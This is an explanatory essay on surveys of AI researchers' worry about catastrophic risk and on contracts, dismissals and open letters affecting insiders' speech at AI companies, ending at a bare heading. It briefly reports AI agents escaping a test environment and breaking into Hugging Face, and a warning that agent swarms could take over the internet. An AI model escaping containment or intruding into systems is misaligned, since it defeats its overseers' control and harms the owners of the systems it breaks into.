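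He may have come to believe that OpenAI could manage the danger. He also had new reasons to sound optimistic, with investors to satisfy and a government that wanted to build AI quickly rather than restrain it. Critics who had called the 2023 warnings a sales pitch could say he dropped them once he no longer needed them. Those who thought the warnings sincere could say he was now hiding his worry, which would make his later optimism the preference falsification. His public remarks alone don't show which explanation is true, or whether he believed the statement he signed in 2023.

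The tone shifted again in 2026. In September, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down, and that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Altman was more guarded that month. He criticized "blind optimism" and "doomerism", at least when people used doomerism to gain power or impose a worldview, and said he had expected Congress to act when he testified in 2023 (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

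## Surveys that disagree on how many AI researchers are worried

The claim that AI researchers hide their concern about AI risk from one another depends on how many say in confidence that they are worried. Three surveys have asked them, and their estimates of the share worried about catastrophe are 3 percent, between 38 and 51 percent, and 77 percent.

### The three surveys

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The team asked all of them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g.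 human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents put a probability on | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming such machines exist | 38% | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 41% | 5% |
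| AI advances causing it at any time | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 51% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI overall. Yet the question about losing control drew the highest estimates. Different people answered each version of the question, and the difference in how many chose 10 percent or above, 47 versus 51 percent, is small enough to be chance. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent only because most people answer in round numbers and slightly more than half chose 10 percent or above.

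In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analyzed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. Their main question was the open-ended "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They preferred not to ask for probabilities, which they thought hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. On another question, 54 percent said AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent said the two were roughly equal, and 9 percent said there were more risks, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

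Severin Field's much smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with several statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

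### What the 3 percent leaves out

One researcher on the London team read a tenth of the open answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three of them. The team counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" in a separate safety category, which had 1.6 percent. Alignment and control had 4.0 percent, advanced AI 2.0 percent, and human disempowerment 1.0 percent.

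These five categories add up to 12 percent, but an answer could fall into several of them, so the share of people who named at least one is between 4 and 12 percent. Some of those people weren't worried about a catastrophe. The team's example for alignment and control is about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could apply to a bad system for approving loans. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control. Even if the share is 12 percent, nearly nine in ten people named something else.

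The question asked for only one greatest worry, so a low score doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. Only 4.5 percent named bias, for example, but that doesn't mean the rest don't care whether AI systems discriminate. When respondents to the London survey chose from a list of AI's possible harms, 77 percent selected misinformation, but only 8.8 percent named it as their greatest worry. Similarly, 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0 percent wrote about privacy. If worry about extinction shrank by similar factors, 3.4 percent in the open answers would correspond to between 30 and 55 percent on a list. This is only arithmetic, but it shows that the London and AI Impacts figures need not conflict.

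The surveys also agree on which concern ranks first. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh.

### Wording, samples and money

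Field's 77 percent is high partly because the statement is easy to agree with. It says what technical researchers *should* worry about, so a respondent could agree while putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent, much as most people think engineers should worry about bridges collapsing. The statement also doesn't define "catastrophe".

The samples differ as well. AI Impacts invited only authors at leading venues. The London team invited researchers with papers on a public preprint site, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Field mostly invited NeurIPS authors, but recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. They made up 9 percent of the sample. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75 percent of the other respondents would still have agreed, so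 the safety researchers hardly explain the result.

All three surveys had low response rates, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. The rate was 15 percent for AI Impacts and about 10 percent for Field. The London team reports 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analyzed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent. The team dropped roughly a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondents hadn't ticked a consent box.

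Each team also had a point of view. AI Impacts received money for its survey from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Field compares skepticism about AI safety with skepticism about climate science and warns that it could be catastrophic. O’Donovan and colleagues describe their 3 percent figure as a corrective to "long-term, speculative risks" and want policymakers to deal with present ones. None of this suggests that anyone tampered with the answers, but people who study extinction are likely to ask about it, while those who think it gets too much attention are likely to leave it for respondents to bring up.

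### The argument over AI Impacts' design

Several researchers objected to the 2023 round in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich, who had criticized the extinction statement, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some made respondents assume machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

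The results don't bear out his worry about that assumption. The question that contained it got a lower share of estimates of 10 percent or more than any of the three extinction questions, which didn't contain it.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would kill everyone. This is a stronger criticism, because a respondent who can't picture the mechanism has little to base a number on. Dietterich doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Asking for a probability also suggests to respondents that the event is plausible enough to take seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. It grants that the estimates are unreliable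 as forecasts, but says they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the team hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

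Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond, or that unworried ones quit at the questions about extinction. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. AI Impacts calculated that the medians would still have been 5 percent even if the 5 percent who quit had been the least concerned of all and the least concerned 5 percent of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

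People may also write "5 percent" when they mean "almost certainly not". In another study, college graduates gave estimates of the chance of extinction that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the AI Impacts results, since someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. She is more troubled by the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". She included it to cover scenarios that amount to the end of humanity without killing everybody, but some respondents' comments suggest that they were thinking of these more than of literal extinction. Headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity" may therefore overstate what researchers meant.

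AI Impacts' best reply to the charge of bias also weakens the theory that researchers hide their concern. Only 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in the social impact of machines smarter than people. When Grace looked only at those who had thought about it little or hardly at all, their median was also 5 percent, so enthusiasts hadn't pushed up the overall median. But one of the answers in that group was "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who had never considered the subject and came up with 10 percent on the spot had not been hiding a worry from colleagues.

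### One researcher, three answers

The same person could count as worried in one survey and unworried in another without changing their mind. For example, a hypothetical computer vision researcher might think AI will probably be very good for the world. When AI Impacts asks, she gives a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. When the London team asks for her greatest worry, she writes about fake videos, because she saw one last week, and she ticks "more benefits than risks". On Field's questionnaire, she agrees that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, because 10 percent isn't negligible. She also agrees that the risks are overstated, because the people she hears discussing them seem to think doom is likely.

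Survey respondents often expressed both hope and fear. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey read a summary of Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system may follow its instructions to the letter without doing what people meant. Of these respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. A researcher who holds both views would rarely bring up extinction at lunch, even if she did not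 fear her colleagues.

### Private concern before and after the 2023 letters

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023, about five months after the extinction statement. The questions were nearly identical, so comparing the answers gives a rough test of whether private concern grew as public warnings became more common.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
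|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance | | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least 10% | | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers came to expect powerful AI 13 years sooner, but didn't become more afraid of it. On the question that everyone answered, they seemed slightly less afraid. This supports the theory of hidden concern in one respect, because a sharp rise in private concern in 2023 could by itself have explained why so many more people were talking about it. The survey found no such rise, and the median was the same 5 percent in 2016, before Yudkowsky wrote about fire alarms.

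The apparent fall from 48 to 38 percent may not be real. In 2022 only 73 percent of respondents finished the survey, and 179 of the 738 never answered the question about long-run outcomes. If all 179 would have given the worst outcome less than a 10 percent chance, the true figure for 2022 was about 36 percent, and concern didn't fall. That is an extreme assumption, but even a milder version would shrink the gap. AI Impacts' defense that hardly anyone dropped out applies only to the 2023 survey.

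AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023. This probably mattered less, since respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

The median answer among thousands of researchers can stay the same while the people who matter most for a public statement change their minds. Hinton and Bengio both became much more worried between the two rounds, but neither they nor the few hundred signers of the extinction statement would have moved the median. Some researchers may also have become alarmed by GPT-4 while others grew tired of warnings about doom, and these changes would cancel out. The rounds drew separate samples, so they can't show how many individuals became more or less worried.

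The largest change in the table came before ChatGPT and both letters. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by only two points afterwards. That looks more like the effect of the gradual conversation Grace described in her reply to Yudkowsky than a response to an alarm.

All of these answers are now old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and was still preparing the results in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 percent said faster progress would. Opinion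 has probably shifted toward caution since then, though favoring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling more hopeful about one. Researchers may also favor a slowdown because they worry about lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

### The case for silent skeptics

The surveys can also support the opposite of what Hendrycks told the *New York Times*, namely that LeCun's "silent majority" is real. Perhaps most researchers said little about extinction before 2023 because it didn't worry them much, and those who kept quiet afterwards thought the warnings were overblown.

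A good deal of evidence suggests that most AI researchers are not privately alarmed about catastrophic risk. When researchers could name any worry about AI in confidence, about nine in ten chose something other than losing control of AI or dying from it. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a government survey, so the experts were less worried than the people from whom they were supposedly hiding their concern. Field's safety researchers all rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 47 percent of the other experts accepted it. Even in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which critics accuse of inflating concern, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent. Fifty-five percent also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to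 misunderstandings of AI research.

On this view, when a researcher who works on medical imaging never mentions extinction, the silence accurately reflects their priorities. In Gavrilets and colleagues' equation, someone who is only slightly worried stays silent even when they judge their colleagues correctly, because speaking isn't worth the trouble. This view also fits the language researchers surveyed in 2022, whose average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. If anyone was holding back, it may have been skeptics who saw colleagues sign the extinction statement and thought it pointless to argue with Hinton.

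Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. In the survey, 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation is weak (−.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about such ideas. Respondents also read a short passage during the survey, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of what serious study would do, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments.

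The skeptics' case explains why ordinary researchers stay silent better than it explains why the most worried do. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents, about a thousand people, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many were probably guessing. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, and it would be strange for them to keep quiet because the subject was "not a priority". If many researchers were hiding their worry, they are most likely in this group, which is a minority of the field.

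Suppose a department has 100 researchers whose views match the combined results of two different surveys. If asked, 38 would put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and three would name it as their greatest worry unprompted. A new doctoral student who heard only those three would think the other 97 were unconcerned and be wrong about 35 of them, even though nobody had hidden anything. The student would still be right that most of the department put the danger below 10 percent.

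## Contracts, pay and dismissal as reasons for silence inside AI companies

In early 2024, a researcher at OpenAI could have known exactly how many colleagues were worried about AI and still had a good reason to say nothing in public. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and its exit papers threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. If threats like this kept insiders quiet, they hadn't necessarily misjudged one another's concern about AI, and showing them how widespread it was would have changed little.

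### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. According to Piper's reporting, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes, the agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. The threat concerned vested equity, a stake in the company that employees had already earned as part of their pay.

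Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticize the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

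Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the papers, and that he "did not know this was happening". Days later, as Gizmodo reported, Vox published leaked documents showing that some employees had only a week to decide. Altman and other executives had signed the documents. He may not have read the clause, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

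On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism unless OpenAI had promised not to criticize them either, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon apologized for the distress.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the clause could still have worked as a threat for five years. Its effects were also hard to see, because a former employee who had signed away the right to complain sounded just like one who had nothing to complain about. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why, and other people could only speculate. People who took such silence for contentment would have underestimated how worried OpenAI's former staff were, so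 a contract can cause pluralistic ignorance.

However, the agreements explain only a narrow kind of silence. They applied to people leaving OpenAI and banned criticism of the company. They can't explain why university researchers seldom discussed extinction, and they didn't stop an OpenAI employee from saying that AI might kill everyone, which Altman had more or less said himself.

### Thirteen signers

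On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments did not oversee the companies effectively. Yet confidentiality agreements, they said, stopped employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, since they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signers didn't involve breaking the law.

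They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money that employees have earned.
- Employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies should let employees raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
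- Companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, and none of them worked for an AI company.

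OpenAI employees had signed the extinction statement a year before, along with their chief executive. That statement was more frightening than anything the thirteen asked for, but it didn't criticize OpenAI. The contrast suggests that by 2024 it was fairly safe to express fear of AI publicly, but risky to say that one's own employer was handling it badly. But only a handful of people from a large company signed, so the table can't show how many others agreed but were too afraid to sign even anonymously.

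The signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying newspaper coverage. He said that, in the view of some employees, Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested the signers' agreements may have kept them from saying more. They may also have had no scandal to reveal, since a person can reasonably object to a company's plans without catching it in wrongdoing. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record.

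### The letter on SB 1047

In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them and guard against severe harm. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The employees wrote that such models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it at the end of the month.

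This was about eight times as many people as had signed in June, but they didn't all take the same risk by signing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic's chief executive had told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk, who owned xAI, had endorsed it. Signing therefore meant publicly disagreeing with the company for an OpenAI employee, but not for an Anthropic employee. Former employees no longer had a job to lose, though some still had shares. The total therefore overstates how many people were willing to contradict their employer. It also doesn't show that insiders had just discovered one another's concern, because supporting a particular bill is milder than accusing one's employer of recklessness.

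### When numbers help

Common knowledge of concern would not have removed these risks, since a manager can still dismiss a critic whose colleagues all openly agree. But a company can replace one researcher more easily than a thousand. Suppose it is willing to lose five employees over a public statement, and each has a job and shares worth $2 million. If five people sign, all five can expect to be dismissed. If 500 sign and the company picks five at random, each signer's risk is 1 percent and the expected loss falls to $20,000. Each person therefore wants to sign only if many others do. Common knowledge can help solve this coordination problem, as can an organizer who collects names in private.

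The calculation assumes that the company would choose people at random. It might instead pick the organizers, which would discourage anyone from organizing the next statement. Acting in a large group also gives less protection against a clause like OpenAI's than against dismissal, because canceling the shares of 500 people who have already left would not stop projects the way dismissing 500 researchers would. The main deterrents would be lawsuits, bad publicity and the reaction of the remaining staff.

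When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and he was back within days. They were supporting a popular chief executive, however, so their success doesn't show that a large group of critics would be equally safe. The following spring, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had refused to sign the letter. He says the company was angry that he had sent the board a memo about its poor security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

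### Speaking out or persuading from inside

In 2025, researchers who agreed about the danger still disagreed about whether insiders should say so publicly. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that people who fear extinction too often talk instead about risks they think are more acceptable to raise, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said listeners notice embarrassment, so someone who treats the fear of extinction as shameful teaches others to do the same, and may then conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. In his experience, elected officials were more receptive than his colleagues expected.

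His critics replied that some of this caution was sincere. One participant, who put the risk closer to 25 percent than 90 percent, would not call for an end to the race to superintelligence without qualification, because a badly designed stop might make things worse. The participant compared such a call to Iranians rightly wanting to be rid of the Shah without asking what would replace him. Another participant said that many people in the field wished AI development would stop but doubted that anyone could arrange it well, and told outsiders that stopping was naive. If so, they were giving a false impression of what they wanted, which is close to preference falsification even if everything they said was true.

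A separate call that year for safety researchers to take a public stance led to a long exchange between Soares and Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind. Soares wanted employees of AI companies to say that they would prefer everyone, including their own employer, to shut down. He said that when companies warn politicians of a grave danger but keep building, the politicians conclude that the companies don't believe the warning. He thought as few as a dozen respected people could change what colleagues in their company felt able to say, which might eventually make it easier for its leaders to speak up too.

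Nanda doubted that more than 50 of the industry's thousands of employees would publicly say such a thing, or that it would add much when Hinton had already said it. He agreed with trying to change a company's culture but thought an internal memo, or frightening examples posted where colleagues would see them, would do more than public statements. Most safety researchers have no public profile, and their colleagues read the company's internal messages but don't keep track of what safety researchers say on podcasts.

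His main worry was that senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to their advice on how to build AI. One person speaking out could therefore reduce colleagues' influence as well as their own, and more people speaking out might reduce it further. He was less afraid of dismissal, since a company that fired someone for an opinion would risk creating a martyr. An employee who embarrassed the company would more likely lose permission to give interviews.

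Nanda conceded that viewers of his interviews might draw wrong conclusions from what he left out. He thought audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. Soares thought such omissions misled a public that urgently needed to know. He argued that a researcher whose company forbade even a passing remark that the situation was insane should press the company to change the rule and, if that failed, resign and say why.

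A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. The researcher had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when leaving the company would have been no great loss, and in hindsight often couldn't name anything worth fearing. The researcher argued that people in large organizations mostly track what everyone else seems to be tracking, and that quiet diplomacy reinforces the taboo. The researcher suggested looking for something to say that was so reasonable that being fired for it would plainly be unjust, because then even the firing would help the cause.

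The two sides disagreed about why Washington had begun to take AI risk seriously. The former OpenAI researcher thought more had changed after ChatGPT than in years of discreet lobbying. Another participant pointed out that ChatGPT demonstrated what AI could do, so the change showed that people respond to evidence rather than to a few brave speakers. Neither side had a case that settled whether memos or public statements work better inside a company. Successful memos usually stay secret, so internal persuasion is hard for outsiders to judge, and researchers who rely on it add little to what the wider field knows about how worried insiders are.

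### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Nanda's expectation that companies would avoid creating martyrs was tested a year later, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news came out on October 1, 2026, and the company said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

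Their work had involved some of OpenAI's most sensitive problems. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

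A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak was told orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. In the letter, the three added that she had clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

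Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning readable enough to reveal bad behavior. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as believing that the three researchers lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

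OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such work.

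The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not given specifics, so nobody outside the company can check its claim, though employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. The researchers gave more detail, but it is their own account, and they may not know everything the company holds against them. They confirm that Wang opened a sensitive email and that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules, which the researchers say OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which was later made popular by Pacing the Frontier, a statement that 394 OpenAI employees signed in July 2026. Neither side gave this as a reason.

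OpenAI employees' willingness to speak depends less on why the company dismissed the three researchers than on why employees think it did. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A vague rule can deter more people than a clear one, because cautious employees avoid anything that might be forbidden. If OpenAI's account is true, its staff may now be overestimating the danger of raising concerns, and publishing clear rules would reassure them. If the researchers are right, the fear is justified and only a change in the company's behavior would help. The evidence that staff were afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, who no longer worked there.

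According to the letter, OpenAI's employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. If so, a worried researcher there would have heard plenty of colleagues express the same worry, which counts against the theory that worried insiders didn't know about one another. The risk came from sharing the worry, or the information behind it, outside the company.

### What the law changes

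California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, weakens some of these reasons for silence. It bars large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, similar to part of what the Right to Warn signers had asked for. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect a wider range of workers and stop companies from making them sign those rights away.

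Both are designed for reports to officials or managers, so they give little protection to a researcher who wants to warn the public. They probably wouldn't cover Korbak's conversations with METR either, since METR is a private nonprofit. Even an employee who is legally protected may get compensation only after losing a job and spending years in court. The law gives even less protection against the consequence that worried Nanda most, because no court can make senior managers take a safety researcher's advice.

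## Pacing the Frontier, the company employees' statement of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown of AI development possible. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request the same day. Employees of AI companies need less legal protection for signing a warning when their managers sign it too.

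### What the signers asked for

Pacing the Frontier (2026) says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools.

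The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down at some point (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement doesn't mention extinction, and it leaves open what should trigger a slowdown and who would decide on one.

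People who wanted very different things could therefore sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon become urgent. Their colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences, but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable".

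Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) reports that employees organized the statement with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Management was also involved. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter.

The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2, including Sutskever, who by then had his own company (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). About 86 percent of the 1,324 had therefore signed by the end of the first day. If most signers had been waiting to see other people's names, as in Granovetter's model, more of them should have joined after publication. Some of the first 1,134 may have signed in the hours after publication, but the organizers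 had evidently gathered most of their support before the public saw the list.

### Knowing what rivals would accept

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety had instead wanted to establish common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. By 2026 an OpenAI employee would already have known that some colleagues were worried, but it was less clear whether people at Anthropic, Google and Meta would accept a joint slowdown.

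Whether that knowledge helps depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side also does better by racing when the other slows. Some invented scores, which measure how good each outcome is for one company, show why this matters.

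| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 0 |
| Company races, and winning alone is tempting | 5 | 2 |
| Company races, and winning alone is frightening | 3 | 2 |

A tempted company races whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0, so even certainty that the rival would slow down wouldn't change its decision. A frightened company would rather slow down if its rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds, so a statement that raised the company's estimate from 50 to 80 percent would lead it to slow down instead of racing.

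The tools the signers requested could help with the tempted company. If inspectors could catch a company that raced while its rival slowed, and a penalty lowered its payoff by two points, its 5 would become a 3 and it would face the same choice as the frightened company. Schulman's reason for signing therefore addresses a different obstacle from the statement's request. Common knowledge can reassure companies that already want to slow down together, and verification and penalties can make the other companies want to as well.

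The signatures were only indirect evidence of what rivals would do. Employees said the tools for a slowdown should exist, but not that they would accept one, and most of them have no power over their company's plans. The list also covered few of the relevant competitors. Of the first 1,134 signers, all but 18 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Musk's xAI was missing. American companies learned almost nothing from the list about whether Chinese developers would slow down, although China is one of the main reasons they give for not slowing down themselves.

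### "We Will Not Be Divided"

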